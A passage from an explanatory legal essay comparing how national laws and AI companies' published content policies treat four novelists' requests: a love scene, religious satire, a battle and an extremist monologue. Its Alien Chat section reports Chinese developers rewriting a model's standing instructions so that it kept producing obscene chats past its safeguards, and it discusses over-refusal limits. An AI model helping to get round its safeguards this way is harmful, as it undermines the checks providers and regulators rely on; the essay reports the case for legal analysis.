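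Likelihood requires a reasonable probability that the speech would incite action against the group, and the causal link must be fairly direct. No attack has to take place. The probability is close to zero for a chapter of a literary novel.

An ordinary monologue is therefore not a crime under the Rabat test, because it fails at least the intent and likelihood criteria. The result could change if an organiser with a following removed the narrator's name and posted the otherwise almost unchanged speech on the eve of a march.

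### What a model can know when the request arrives

A court applies these factors after publication, with witnesses. A model has only the conversation, the developer's instructions and perhaps a web search. It can judge content and form best because it is about to write the text, though it seldom has the rest of the book. It may know a country's history of ethnic tension but not that a riot broke out the night before. It cannot confirm who the user is, and it has to rely on the user's own account of their intent, which a propagandist could falsify. Extent and likelihood depend on what the user does with the text.

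A rule that made the model refuse all hateful speech, whoever the speaker was, would thus decide the matter on one factor out of six and exclude Orelsan's characters along with real propaganda. Believing everyone who mentions a novel would be no better. Some features of a request are evidence of intent. A named narrator, a plot and a second character who listens or objects suggest fiction. A request to remove the narrator, insert a real organisation's slogans and divide the speech into social media posts suggests another use. These features are not proof, but they give a provider better grounds for a decision than the hateful words alone. OpenAI's fixed rule on hateful content, like any such rule, has to operate at this early point.

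The model can also tie the speech to its speaker through a setting, a personal grievance and perhaps a lie that the reader can catch. Such details make the text harder to reuse as a pamphlet, and they often improve the writing. A disclaimer in the middle of the chapter would do neither, and none of the laws compared here requires one.

### The monologue under each law

| Country | What is punished | How art counts | Who can be punished | Latest leading ruling or case |
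|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Incitement to imminent lawless action, but not hate speech as such | No exemption needed | Whoever incites such action | *Brandenburg* (1969) and *R.A.V.* (1992) |
| Germany | Inciting hatred, denying Nazi genocide, using banned symbols | Written exception for symbols and most distribution; the constitution covers the rest | Speakers, distributors and users of symbols | Federal Court of Justice (2007), on crossed-out swastikas |
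| France | Publicly insulting a group or inciting hatred or violence against it | No written exemption; courts give art more room | Authors, performers and publishers | Orelsan (2016) |
| England and Wales | Threatening, abusive or insulting material meant or likely to stir up racial hatred | Courts judge a play as a whole | Publishers, presenters and directors, but not actors who follow direction | No leading case on a play |
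| South Africa | Words that a reasonable listener would take as intended to harm and spread hatred | Genuine artistic creativity is exempt | Whoever publishes or communicates them, under civil law | Refusal of the song appeal (March 2025); *Ackerman* (October 2026) |
| Russia | Inciting hatred; justifying terrorism | No reliable protection | Writers and directors, even for characters' words | Berkovich and Petriychuk (2024) |

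The South African *Ackerman* ruling matters most for private conversations. On 7 October 2026 the Supreme Court of Appeal upheld a R500,000 order against a white businessman who had repeatedly used a racist slur for Black people while talking to a white associate (allAfrica's *Private Conversation Is No Shield for Racist Language Such As the K-Word* (2026)). The businessman relied on a 2021 Constitutional Court judgment that hate speech law should not extend to private communications, lawyers explain in the Mail & Guardian's *Private words, public consequences* (2026). The trial court had held in *Amaning and Others v Ackerman* (2024) that a person can "communicate" words without spreading them widely, and that business talk falls outside the intimate personal sphere.

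The case did not involve art or a machine. A novelist alone with a chatbot is not obviously communicating with another person, although a court might say that the provider is communicating with the novelist. Once the novelist emails the monologue to an editor, two people are communicating, and the novelist would need the exemption for genuine artistic creativity.

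## Working out which countries' laws reach a model provider

The laws compared so far matter to a provider only if a court or regulator can apply them to it. To find out whether one can, a provider can ask four questions in order. Does the country claim authority over a service run from abroad? Can it enforce that claim? Does its law treat the provider, the developer or the user as the maker or publisher of generated text? Does an answer that only one person reads count as published?

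### Claims over services run from abroad

In *LICRA v Yahoo* (2000), the anti-racism league LICRA and another French group sued Yahoo in Paris over Nazi memorabilia that users were auctioning on its American site. French law forbade displaying such objects for sale, while American law protected it. Yahoo argued that its site was aimed at Americans. The judge found that the harm occurred in France, where people could see the auctions, and noted that Yahoo showed French visitors advertisements in French.

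Yahoo also argued that it could not tell where its visitors were. Three experts told the court that internet addresses would identify about 70% of French users, and that asking visitors to declare their nationality might raise the figure to about 90%. In November 2000 the judge gave Yahoo three months to keep French users out of the auctions and set a penalty of 100,000 francs for each day it was late. This was an early order for geoblocking, which means withholding a feature or an answer from users who appear to be in a given place.

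Some authorities have asked for more than a local block. France's data protection authority fined Google €100,000 for refusing to remove certain search results about individuals from all its sites worldwide. In *Google v CNIL* (2019), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that EU law requires removal across the Union but not beyond it. It added that EU law does not stop a national authority from ordering worldwide removal after weighing privacy against freedom of information.

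Nine days later the same court decided *Glawischnig-Piesczek v Facebook Ireland*. A Facebook user had called an Austrian politician a "corrupt oaf". The court held that a national court may order a host to remove such a post worldwide, within the limits of international law. The order may also cover equivalent posts that the host can recognize without making its own judgment. Neither case involved art, but a provider cannot rely on either to limit a European order to Europe.

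An Australian judge was more cautious. In April 2024 a teenager stabbed a bishop during a livestreamed church service in Sydney, and the eSafety Commissioner, Australia's online safety regulator, ordered X to remove 65 posts containing the footage. X blocked the posts in Australia, but people there could still see them through a VPN, which disguises a user's location. The Commissioner therefore asked the Federal Court to make X hide them from everyone. Justice Kennett refused in May. The statute required "all reasonable steps", and he did not think it reasonable for an Australian regulator to decide what people in every other country could see. The Commissioner dropped the case in June.

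All these orders concerned items at specific addresses. A model has no stored copy of the religious satire to delete, and it could write a new version for the next person who asked. A court would have to order the provider to stop producing that kind of text. The provider could comply by filtering requests from that country, which would not affect users elsewhere, or by retraining the model, which would change what users everywhere received.

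### Enforcing a claim against a foreign company

Yahoo banned Nazi items from its auctions in January 2001, although it denied that the French order was the reason. It also asked a court in California to declare the French penalties unenforceable in the United States. Yahoo won at first, but in 2006 a divided federal appeals court dismissed the suit. Some judges thought the suit was premature because the French groups had not tried to collect the penalties, and others thought the California court had no power over those groups. The dismissal left open whether the First Amendment blocks enforcement of such a judgment. In 2010 Congress settled the point for defamation by barring American courts from enforcing foreign libel judgments that fall short of American free speech standards.

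An American company with no staff, property or paying customers in a country may decide to ignore that country's regulators. *Grokking the Online Safety Act* (Rei-Anderson, 2026) notes that 4chan, an American image board under investigation in Britain, rejects the British regulator's authority over services based in the United States.

Large providers can rarely ignore a country's laws, even if they have no office there. Brazil's Supreme Court blocked X nationwide in August 2024 after the company defied its orders and closed its local office. The court also froze the Brazilian accounts of Starlink, which Elon Musk also controls. X paid its fines and returned in October. A state can block a chatbot without the provider's help, as Indonesia and Malaysia did with Grok in January 2026.

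People risk arrest when they travel to a country whose laws prohibit what they have published online. Fredrick Töben published Holocaust denial on a website run from Australia, and German authorities arrested him when he visited Mannheim in 1999. Germany's Federal Court of Justice later held that German law applied to the site because people in Germany could open it.

A provider that considers only its own legal exposure will miss the risk to its users, who may be prosecuted under laws that cannot be enforced against the provider. Pakistan would struggle to bring an American executive to trial under Section 295-C, one of its blasphemy laws, but its police could easily arrest a novelist in Lahore who had asked a model for religious satire.

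### Whose community standard applies inside the United States

Two conditions of the *Miller* test depend on local standards, so the same conflict arises between American states. Robert and Carleen Thomas ran a pornographic dial-up bulletin board from Milpitas, California. A postal inspector in Memphis joined under a false name and downloaded pictures, and a Tennessee jury convicted the couple by the standards of its own community. The Sixth Circuit appeals court upheld the convictions in *United States v. Thomas* (1996). The couple wanted the court to recognize a separate community of computer users. The judges saw no need, because the Thomases approved each member, knew where members lived, and could have turned away people from stricter places.

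*United States v. Kilbride* (2009) concerned two men who sent pornographic spam and had no control over where people would open it. The Ninth Circuit, which covers California, held that juries should apply a national standard to obscenity online. It still upheld the convictions because the law had been too unsettled for the trial judge's instructions to count as plain error. Another appeals court declined to follow *Kilbride* the next year, and the Supreme Court has not resolved the disagreement.

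Many leading AI companies are in California, but federal prosecutors can bring an obscenity case wherever the material is received. A provider with paying subscribers has their billing addresses, so its position is more like the Thomases' than the spammers'. The novelist's love scene is safe under either ruling, because a work's serious value does not depend on local opinion. The jury's standard matters more to a developer who sells sexual chat with no literary purpose.

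### The Alien Chat case

Jurisdiction was simple in the Alien Chat case because a Shanghai-based company had created the app and only the language model was foreign. The operators launched it in May 2023, marketed it to young people as a source of intimacy and emotional support, and promoted it with a popularity chart of AI characters and rewards for the people who wrote them. By April 2024, when users reported the app to the authorities, about 24,000 of its 116,000 registered users had paid a total of 3.63 million yuan (about $520,000) in membership fees, according to Cao (2026), in *AI software under lens for facilitating porn talk*.

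网易's *大量用户跟AI聊天内容“涉黄”，App开发者、运营者被判刑* (2026) reports that users had generated over four million chat segments. Police examiners found 29% of a sample obscene, but the sample came only from paying users, so it doesn't show what the other 92,000 users did.

The district court that imposed the sentences of four years and eighteen months in September 2025 based its reasoning mainly on the app's standing instructions to the model. It found that the model would not have kept producing obscene content if the defendants had not repeatedly changed those instructions, and that they made the changes to help sexual conversations run smoothly. The instructions expressly permitted explicit sexual content, which the court treated as proof of intent. The defendants' review process covered only the characters' backgrounds, not the messages between users and characters. They had also skipped the security assessment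 and registration that Chinese rules require.

The court held that the defendants, rather than the users, had made the material. It relied on China's 2023 interim measures on generative AI, which make a service provider responsible as a producer for generated content, and on the defendants' decisive role in what the model wrote. *China's First AI Pornography Case Is Adjourned at Second-Instance Trial* (Zhang, 2026) reports that the court also accepted that one-to-one chats lacked the character of dissemination, which would explain why it changed the offence from disseminating the material to making it.

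The defence disputed each step. Zhou Xiaoyang, a lawyer for one of the two developers, argued that the changes were meant to make the characters livelier, that foreign models of the time tended to produce explicit replies anyway, and that users had steered the conversations. Zhou also argued that harm was hard to identify because nobody had shared the chats, and that the authorities should have warned a start-up before prosecuting it. In the South China Morning Post's *Jailed Chinese AI chatbot developers appeal in landmark pornography case*, Yan Erpeng, a law professor at Hainan University, argues that the developers supplied a tool and at most helped users to generate pornography. Yan questions why they should be punished for helping when nobody has charged the users.

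The appeal depended partly on how far the instructions had in fact caused the obscene output. The appeal court opened its hearing on 14 January 2026 and adjourned it to obtain expert evidence. The defence asked for an experiment to test whether the same instructions would always lead to pornography. Zhou told the Southern Metropolis Daily, in a report carried by NetEase (网易), that an expert chosen by the court testified at the second hearing, on 21 May, on matters that included whether large models have obvious defects.

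刘 reports that the appeal court's final ruling of 3 December 2026 added dissemination to the offence, so the court appears to have rejected the trial court's view of private chats. Without the appeal court's reasons, it is unclear whether it counted each private answer as dissemination or meant something else, such as the public promotion of the characters.

The sentences were light by the standards of Chinese obscenity law. The fees came to more than fourteen times the 250,000 yuan at which an online offender can face ten years to life in prison. The novelist Tianyi, by comparison, received ten and a half years for a single book. The court evidently did not apply the money thresholds mechanically, but a developer could hardly count on the same treatment.

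### The Zhejiang convictions

The court in Yuyao, in Zhejiang province, also based its verdict on control. The Legal Daily reports that the six defendants put their service on an overseas platform in January 2025 and took about $24,000 from users, who generated more than 370,000 still images. Hosting the service abroad did not protect them, because Chinese police could arrest them at home. Their sentences ranged from three years and one month to three years and ten months, and none appealed. The judge accepted that a model can generate huge numbers of images with little effort, and said that courts should discount such totals when sentencing. In the Jinhua case, by contrast, the court treated the tool's users as the makers.

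### Maker, helper or user

Chinese courts have thus convicted both developers and users, depending on who profited and who controlled the output. A court in Hubei province jailed a man for ten months for selling dozens of erotic stories written with an AI tool, which earned him about 20,000 yuan, according to the Taiwanese technology site KOC. In a civil case in March 2026, a Beijing court held a user liable for posting defamatory AI-generated videos about a dead livestreamer. The judge said users must check generated content before they publish it, according to China Daily's *Court holds users liable for generated content online* (2026). Chinese law could therefore treat a novelist who sells a generated love scene in China as its maker, whether or not the company that supplied the model is also held liable.

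That company's position is harder to predict. The convicted developers had defeated a model's safeguards, and a provider that keeps its safeguards in place has not. But a provider has more control over its model than any developer does, and the 2023 measures assign a producer's responsibility whether or not anyone breaks a safeguard. For services based abroad, the measures mainly provide for technical blocking.

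Newer Chinese rules do not settle the matter. *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界* (段志超 and colleagues, 2026) describes measures in force since 15 July 2026 for AI services that act like people and form emotional bonds with users. These would cover an app like Alien Chat. *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现* (董慧娟 and 汪彬, 2026) objects that the measures leave the status of the regulated party unclear, and proposes separate duties for direct and indirect providers.

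Other countries have not settled the question either. A German study described in the University of Passau's *Who bears responsibility for AI-generated child pornography?* concludes that technology companies can face prosecution if they tolerate people using their models to make abuse images. The reasoning might extend to other illegal content, though abuse images are a much easier case than a disputed novel.

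In the United States, a 1996 law known as Section 230 protects online services from most civil claims over content that others created. Its two main authors have said that it does not cover text a company's own AI writes. The law has never protected anyone from federal obscenity charges.

### Private answers and the British gap

Laws written for social networks are designed for content that one user posts and others see. Britain's Online Safety Act 2023, for example, requires search services and platforms where users share content to assess and reduce the risk from illegal material. Ofcom, which enforces the Act, explains in *AI chatbots and online regulation* (2025) that the Act does not cover a chatbot if users can interact only with the chatbot and not with each other, it does not search multiple websites or databases, and it cannot generate pornographic content. Ofcom describes the pornography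 rules as covering images, video and audio, so a chatbot that writes the love scene only as prose would seem to fall outside those rules too.

UK law treats some services that carry similar risks differently. Early in 2026 Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, opened an investigation into the social network X over sexualized images made with Grok, but it could not investigate the standalone Grok service in the same way. Prime Minister Keir Starmer promised in February to "shut a legal loophole", DW reported.

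Rei-Anderson doubts that "loophole" is the right word, because the whole Act is designed to limit how widely content spreads. The Act defines user-generated content as content that another user may encounter through the service, so an answer that stays between one person and a chatbot would probably not qualify, even on a platform that the Act covers. Ofcom took a broader view in 2024, when it wrote that anything produced by chatbots that users build and share counts as user-generated. If Rei-Anderson is right, the answer to the fourth question depends on which English statute applies. A private chat with one person can be publication under the Obscene Publications Act, as *R v Smith* held, while a private answer from a chatbot would fall outside the platform duties of the 2023 Act.

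The government opened a consultation on the gap on 8 December 2026. According to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (2026), ministers can use a new power in the Crime and Policing Act 2026 to bring more AI services under the Act, and the government is asking which services to include and what to require of them. The consultation covers image, video and audio generators, as well as tools that act on a user's behalf, and closes on 26 January 2027. Ministers plan to put regulations before Parliament later that year.

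Under the new rules, a provider would have to judge how likely its service is to *produce* illegal content and lower that risk. A duty worded this way would apply whether or not anyone published the text. Ofcom could fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

The government's examples are child sexual abuse material, intimate images made without consent, and encouragement of suicide, none of which resembles the four novelists' requests. The extremist monologue carries the most legal risk, because the Act's list of offences includes stirring up racial hatred. Such a monologue is lawful in most novels, but a provider facing a fine of that size might refuse it anyway. Rei-Anderson sees another danger for writers, which is that providers might have to monitor private conversations to comply, including those that contain a novelist's drafts.

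### Payment companies and app stores

A company can also lose the means to sell lawful material. In July 2025 the Australian campaign group Collective Shout published an open letter urging payment companies to stop handling sales on Steam and itch.io, two online game shops, because they sold games about rape and incest. Steam's owner, Valve, then banned content that might break the rules of its payment processors, card networks or banks, and removed many sexual games. Itch.io hid all its adult works, more than 20,000 by press counts, from search while it reviewed them. It said it had to protect its ability to take payments, and later restored the free works to search.

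Nobody accepted responsibility for the decision. Mastercard said it had not evaluated any game or required any restriction, and that it allows all lawful purchases. Valve replied that Mastercard had dealt with the processors, not Valve, and that the processors had cited a Mastercard rule against sales that could damage its brand. The rule's examples include products that are "patently offensive" and lack "serious artistic value", which resembles the *Miller* test. The game makers had no hearing, whereas a defendant charged under *Miller* gets a jury. The removals also affected customers in countries where the games were lawful.

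Generative AI companies have faced the same pressure. Civitai, a site where people share image models, lost its card processor in May 2025 because it would not give up explicit AI images. A provider that sells an adult mode by subscription would also depend on contracts with payment companies. These companies are less likely to object to the battle and the satire, because their content rules mostly concern sexual or illegal material.

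App stores have wider rules. Apple's guidelines for developers bar "inflammatory religious commentary", which could affect an app built for religious satire. They also bar overtly sexual material, which they define as explicit descriptions or displays meant to arouse erotic "rather than aesthetic or emotional feelings". Apple also enforces national law through its store. In August 2023 it removed many chatbot apps from its Chinese store before China's generative AI rules took effect. A provider can avoid the store by offering its model on a website. If it uses the store, Apple's reviewers decide whether a love scene counts as overtly sexual, and an appeal goes to another panel at Apple.

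## Reading the defaults that AI companies have published

Providers can still write many of their own rules on art within the limits set by courts, payment companies and app stores. Most large providers publish these rules in two kinds of document. One, such as OpenAI's Model Spec, describes how the model should behave. The other, usually called a usage policy, lists what customers may not do with the model, and a customer who breaks it may lose their account. A novelist has to check both, because the model may write a scene that the usage policy forbids the novelist to request.

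Many of the same details matter in a company's rule as in a statute, such as the content it covers and any exception for art. It also matters who can lift the rule, which has no real parallel in criminal law. An act that no criminal statute mentions is lawful, but if a company has no rule on a subject, its model applies general instructions about harm, and the result is harder to predict.

### OpenAI's Model Spec

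OpenAI published its newest Model Spec on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes the revision as a reorganization around five values. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that most rules remain defaults that users and developers can change. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the new text with the old and found them "philosophically and practically similar".

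Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) mentions adjustments to some defaults but lists no change to the rules on sexual, violent or hateful content. The October 2025 wording is therefore still a reasonable, though not certain, guide to those rules. A new default of following relevant social norms could affect the religious satire, depending largely on whose norms the model treats as relevant.

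In the October 2025 text, sexual material involving minors is the only content that OpenAI (2025) bans in every context. Erotica and "extreme gore" come under a system rule, which OpenAI can vary. The model should not produce either except in "artistic or other contexts where sensitive content is appropriate".

That wording seems to protect the love scene, but one of OpenAI's examples suggests otherwise. A user asks for a steamy story about two people having sex on a train, and the approved answer includes the tension but leaves out the explicit detail. A short story is surely a form of art, so OpenAI must require something more than fiction before it treats a context as artistic, though the text does not define what. A novelist who provided the manuscript and explained the scene's purpose would presumably have a better claim than someone who typed one line.

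Under another rule, the model should translate, paraphrase or correct text that the user pastes in, even if it would not have written that text, as long as it adds no new material of the same kind. So the novelist could write the explicit passage alone and then ask the model for help with the grammar.

The battle is easier. The rule covers only extreme gore, and a battle in a war novel has an obvious artistic context.

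Two fixed rules apply to the monologue. The model must not generate hateful content about protected groups, including language that "demeans or dehumanizes", or content that "praises, endorses, or aids" violent extremist agendas. The hate rule has an exception for critical, analytical and educational contexts, and the extremism rule has one for discussion in settings such as news reporting and history. Neither exception mentions art, and the hate exception also requires "an objective point of view", which a fanatic speaking in the first person cannot have. On a literal reading, the model should refuse, and no developer of a fiction-writing product could change that. One could argue, however, that a novel that exposes its narrator is itself a critical context.

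OpenAI has no rule against blasphemy. Its list of protected groups includes religion, which protects believers but leaves doctrines and prophets open to mockery. Users can override a milder default against gratuitous abuse of individuals by making an explicit request. OpenAI therefore permits the satire unless the target shifts from the revered figure to his followers. This fits the aim OpenAI announced in *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025), that people should be free to "explore, debate, and create" with AI without arbitrary restrictions.

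### Anthropic's constitution and usage policy

Anthropic calls its equivalent document a constitution. The 2023 version was a list of principles drawn from sources including the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service, according to Fortune (2026). Under some of those principles, the model was to prefer answers less likely to offend people outside the West. Applied literally to a request for a satire of Muhammad, they would have made refusal the preferred answer in every country.

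Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) replaced the list with a long account of how its model, Claude, should weigh competing considerations. The Decoder reports that rigid rules now apply only to what Anthropic calls "hard constraints". These include constraints on weapons of mass destruction and child sexual abuse material, and none of them applies to the four requests.

The constitution therefore leaves all four to Claude's judgment. Anthropic counts creative expression among the values Claude should weigh, and treats refusing to engage with fiction as a form of excessive caution. It also asks Claude to imagine everyone who might send the same message and to choose the best response to all of them. This favors writing the monologue, since most people who ask for a fanatic's speech in chapter nine are writing a novel, and a propagandist gains little they couldn't find elsewhere.

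Anthropic's usage policy is much stricter about the love scene. The September 2025 version forbids sexually explicit content, including depictions of sexual intercourse, and has no exception for literature. It also forbids promoting violent extremism or hateful behavior, but a monologue in a novel would not obviously do that. Neither document has a rule against blasphemy.

### Google, xAI and Microsoft

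Google's Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy, in its December 2024 version, forbids hate speech, incitement to violence, and sexually explicit content such as material made for pornography or sexual gratification. Google may allow exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic reasons. The artistic exception covers both the love scene and the monologue, but Google decides whether to apply it. Separate guidelines for the Gemini app steer the model away from explicit sexual acts and from gratuitous violence, real or fictional. Neither document mentions blasphemy.

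xAI's acceptable use policy of January 2025 is much shorter. It tells users to obey the law and not to harm people, and its sexual rules concern children and pornographic likenesses of real people. It has no rule on invented sex between adults, on gore, on blasphemy or on hate speech. Safety instructions that xAI later published for Grok stated that there were "no restrictions" on fictional adult sexual content with dark or violent themes.

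The duty to obey the law makes this policy less permissive than it looks. A user in Lahore who requested the satire would break xAI's terms by breaking Pakistan's law, even if Grok wrote the chapter. The policy is also a poor guide to what Grok will do, because xAI can change the model's standing instructions without changing the policy. One such change led to the offensive Turkish posts of July 2025.

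Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct in September 2026. THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026) reports that the draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task, and that Microsoft was not yet using it to train models. These priorities concern who can stop a model and don't determine what a novel may contain.

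The filters in Azure, Microsoft's cloud service for developers, grade text for sexual content, violence, hate and self-harm. By default they block anything of medium severity or above, but developers can adjust the thresholds. The filters have no category for blasphemy. They also have no test of artistic value, so a massacre in a great war novel could score the same as one in a bad imitation. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's consumer AI division, said in October 2025 that the company would not offer an erotica service.

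### The Chinese rules for DeepSeek and Alibaba

DeepSeek and Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, must follow state rules when they serve the public in mainland China. The main ones are the 2023 interim measures that the trial court relied on in the Alien Chat case. They require generated content to uphold "core socialist values", and they forbid violent content, obscenity, ethnic hatred, and the promotion of terrorism or extremism. Providers must also take steps to prevent discrimination on grounds including ethnicity and belief.

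The measures contain no exception for art, although Article 367 of the Criminal Law exempts erotic works of artistic value. A chatbot could therefore be barred from writing a love scene that a court would accept in a printed novel. The measures don't mention blasphemy, but a satire of Islam's prophet could fall under the rules on belief or ethnic hatred.

A Chinese national standard in force since November 2025 requires providers to test their models against the list. A provider must keep at least 500 questions that its model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95% of them. The provider must keep another 500 that the model should answer, and the model may refuse no more than 5% of those. The standard therefore also limits wrongful refusals, but only on the topics in the second set.

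The measures do not apply to services offered only outside mainland China. Both companies also release many of their models for anyone to download. A developer in Chicago can run a copy without the companies' filters, but the copy retains whatever the model learned in training.

### The four requests under each policy

The table gives the published rules as dated above. How the models behave in practice is a separate matter, which only testing can settle.

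| Company and document | Love scene | Satire | Battle | Monologue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Model Spec | Explicit detail only in an artistic or similar context | No rule against it, unless it demeans believers | Extreme gore only in an artistic or similar context | Forbidden on a literal reading, with no exception for art |
| Anthropic, constitution and usage policy | Usage policy forbids explicit sex | Left to the model's judgment | Left to the model's judgment | Left to the model's judgment, but not to promote hatred |
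| Google, prohibited use policy and Gemini guidelines | Forbidden, with a possible artistic exception | No rule against blasphemy | Gratuitous violence discouraged, with a possible artistic exception | Hate speech forbidden, with a possible artistic exception |
| xAI, acceptable use policy | No rule against it | No rule against it, but users must obey the law | No rule against it | No rule on hate speech, but users must obey the law |
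| Microsoft, standard Azure filters | Probably blocked | No filter for blasphemy | Blocked if graphic enough | Probably blocked |
| DeepSeek and Alibaba, Chinese rules | Forbidden as obscene | No blasphemy rule, but rules on belief and ethnicity may apply | Forbidden if officials see it as violent content | Forbidden as ethnic hatred |

### How the defaults compare with national law

None of these companies has copied a single country's law. OpenAI's gore rule is closest to Swiss law on violence, which has a similar exemption for cultural works. Its erotica rule, like the English statute, forbids explicit material unless an artistic purpose excuses it. Its rule on hateful content resembles German law, except that the German exception for banned symbols and most distribution mentions art and OpenAI's does not. A German publisher could therefore lawfully print a monologue that OpenAI's model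 would refuse to write if it followed its rules to the letter.

Google's policy is closer still to the German model, since a single clause allows exceptions to the whole list for art, science and education. But a German court must apply the exception when its terms are met, while Google has said only that it may do so.

Anthropic's constitution is closest to the Canadian approach to obscenity, which is based on the risk of harm and the artistic purpose of the work, but it applies that approach to every subject. Anthropic's usage policy on explicit sex is, as written, stricter than the obscenity law of any of the seven countries compared earlier, because all of them either give artistic value some weight or allow such writing for adults. xAI's policy is the closest to American law. The Azure filters grade depicted injuries without considering the rest of the work, and DeepSeek and Alibaba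 follow Chinese law but omit its exemption for art.

Most of these defaults are stricter on sex and hatred than American law is. The love scene is lawful in the United States, yet only xAI's policy clearly permits it. OpenAI allows its rule on erotica to be adjusted but not its rule on hate, even though American law can punish obscenity but not hate speech as such. A practical argument for OpenAI's choice is that an age check can keep erotica from children but can't show whether a user is a novelist or a propagandist.

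By contrast, none of the documents in the table forbids the satire by name, although it could be a capital crime in Pakistan and lead to an arrest in India. A novelist in Lahore who read every policy would find careful rules about gore but nothing about the most serious danger the chapter poses. The user bears that risk unless the provider has another measure for local law, such as the one OpenAI describes.

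### The Future of Free Speech ratings

The Future of Free Speech, a research institute at Vanderbilt University, made a broader comparison in *That Violates My Policies* (October 2025). It rated the laws of the United States, the European Union, Brazil, South Korea, India and China by how far they protect expression produced with AI. The criteria included AI legislation and the rules on defamation, explicit content, hate speech, elections and copyright. The United States came first and China last.

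The study also rated models from eight companies: Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI. It considered the companies' published policies and the models' answers to prompts on disputed subjects. xAI's Grok ranked at or near the top, and Alibaba's Qwen did badly. These results broadly match the table above, in which xAI has the fewest content rules and the Chinese companies have the least freedom to choose their own.

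The institute exists to defend free expression, and its criteria reflect that. It starts from international human rights standards, so a narrow ban on hate speech rates higher than a broad one, and an American legislature rates well if it leaves AI speech alone. An organization devoted to protecting children or religious minorities could use the same facts to produce nearly the reverse ranking. The ratings also don't account for a user's risk of prison, so a model that declined to write the satire in Lahore would lose marks for a refusal its user might have wanted.

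Some of the criteria do not depend on the institute's outlook. Someone who wants strict defaults has as much reason as someone who wants loose ones to care whether a company publishes its rules and whether users can understand them. The results for particular models have dated faster than the criteria, since the companies have replaced most of the models tested. The results may also be a poor guide for a novelist, because a model that argues both sides of a political dispute may still refuse to write a villain.

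## Choosing a single default and judging whether it is legitimate

A universal default applies the same rule to users in every country, so a novelist in Lahore and a novelist in Chicago get the same treatment. People who object to it may think the rule is wrong, or that the company had no right to make it.

These complaints are independent of each other. A critic could call a provider's ban on all satire of religion unjustified even if an elected world parliament had approved it. If the provider instead adopted exactly the rule the critic wanted, but did so overnight, without giving reasons, and could drop it a week later, the critic could still ask who gave the company that power. That second complaint is about legitimacy, which depends on whether the people subject to a rule have good reason to accept it as rightly made, even if they dislike it.

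A provider could base the content of its default on the strictest law anywhere, the law of its home country, international human rights law, a minimum that differing moral views share, or the preferences of the world's public.

### The strictest law anywhere

A provider could apply the most restrictive law on each subject to everyone, so that no user would receive a text that was illegal where they lived. The novelist in Lahore has more to lose from a bad default than anyone else, and a rule that puts that person first has an obvious moral appeal. The novelist in Chicago would lose only some help, since anyone there can still write a satire without AI.

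However, the combined rule would be stricter than the law of any actual country. It would apply Pakistan's limits on satire, China's on love scenes and Russia's on convincing fanatical characters. Some laws even contradict each other. Cyprus made it a crime in 2015 to deny the Armenian genocide, while Turkish prosecutors charged the novelist Elif Shafak in 2006 because Armenian characters in one of her novels spoke of it, though a court acquitted her. Under the combined rule, a character could neither affirm nor deny the genocide. Any government could also extend a new ban worldwide by passing it at home.

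Limiting this approach to laws that threaten users with serious punishment would remove many petty bans, but it would keep Pakistan's blasphemy law and China's obscenity law, which would restrict writers in other countries the most. Refusing to write a satire for someone in New York doesn't protect anyone in Lahore. The danger to users is a good reason to treat users in dangerous places differently, but not to restrict everyone else.

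### The provider's home law

A provider could take the law of its home country as its default, so an American provider would use American law and a Chinese provider Chinese law. Home law has practical advantages that the other candidates lack. It already exists in detail, courts apply it to real disputes, and the company has to obey it anyway. In a democracy, the people who live under it can also change it.

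A company's home law seems a poor source for a default that applies to users abroad. David Kaye, then the UN's independent expert on freedom of expression, studied social media companies for the UN Human Rights Council. His *Report of the Special Rapporteur* (2018) called national laws inappropriate for companies that want common rules for users in many countries and cultures. It also warned that automated moderation based on the assumptions of a company's home country risks serious discrimination against users elsewhere. Taking the default from home law looks even worse if DeepSeek does it, because a novelist in Chicago would then get the Chinese rule on love scenes.

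An American could reply that the two cases differ, because a permissive default imposes nothing on people who never ask for satire, while a restrictive one denies it to everyone who does. This is a reasonable point, although many believers object to blasphemy existing at all, not just to having to read it. But the argument supports permissive rules from any country, including Canada, so it doesn't depend on the company being American.

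American law also gives a provider less guidance than it seems to. The First Amendment limits what the government may ban, and a company that wrote everything it protects would produce racist abuse on request. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, points out that the Covenant requires governments to ban hate speech that American courts say the government may not ban.

### International human rights law

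Kaye proposed that companies use a standard most governments had already accepted. By 2018, 170 states had ratified the Covenant, whose Article 19 protects expression "regardless of frontiers". Kaye called his approach "human rights by default". A company would write the Covenant's principles into its terms of service, and any rule restricting speech would have to meet the same three-part test as a state's law. The Covenant does not bind companies, so Kaye relied on the UN's Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights. These are non-binding standards, adopted in 2011, under which companies should respect human rights wherever they operate.

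The strength of this standard is that it belongs to no single country. Governments continue to endorse it. In July 2026 the UN Human Rights Council unanimously adopted a resolution, described in Media Rights Agenda's *Landmark UN Human Rights Council Resolution*, that reaffirms the right to free expression, including "in the form of art". A company can also use the standard to resist a government, because a treaty that the government has joined is harder for it to dismiss than the company's own rules. In 2020 Facebook invoked human rights law when it said it would challenge a Thai order to block a million-member group that criticized the king.

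Di Stefano (2024), in *The “Limits” of International Human Rights Law in Content Moderation*, calls Kaye's report a turning point. Evelyn Douek, a legal scholar then at Harvard, gives the fullest critique of the report in *The Limits of International Law in Content Moderation* (2021). She shares most of Kaye's aims but doubts that international law can settle hard cases.

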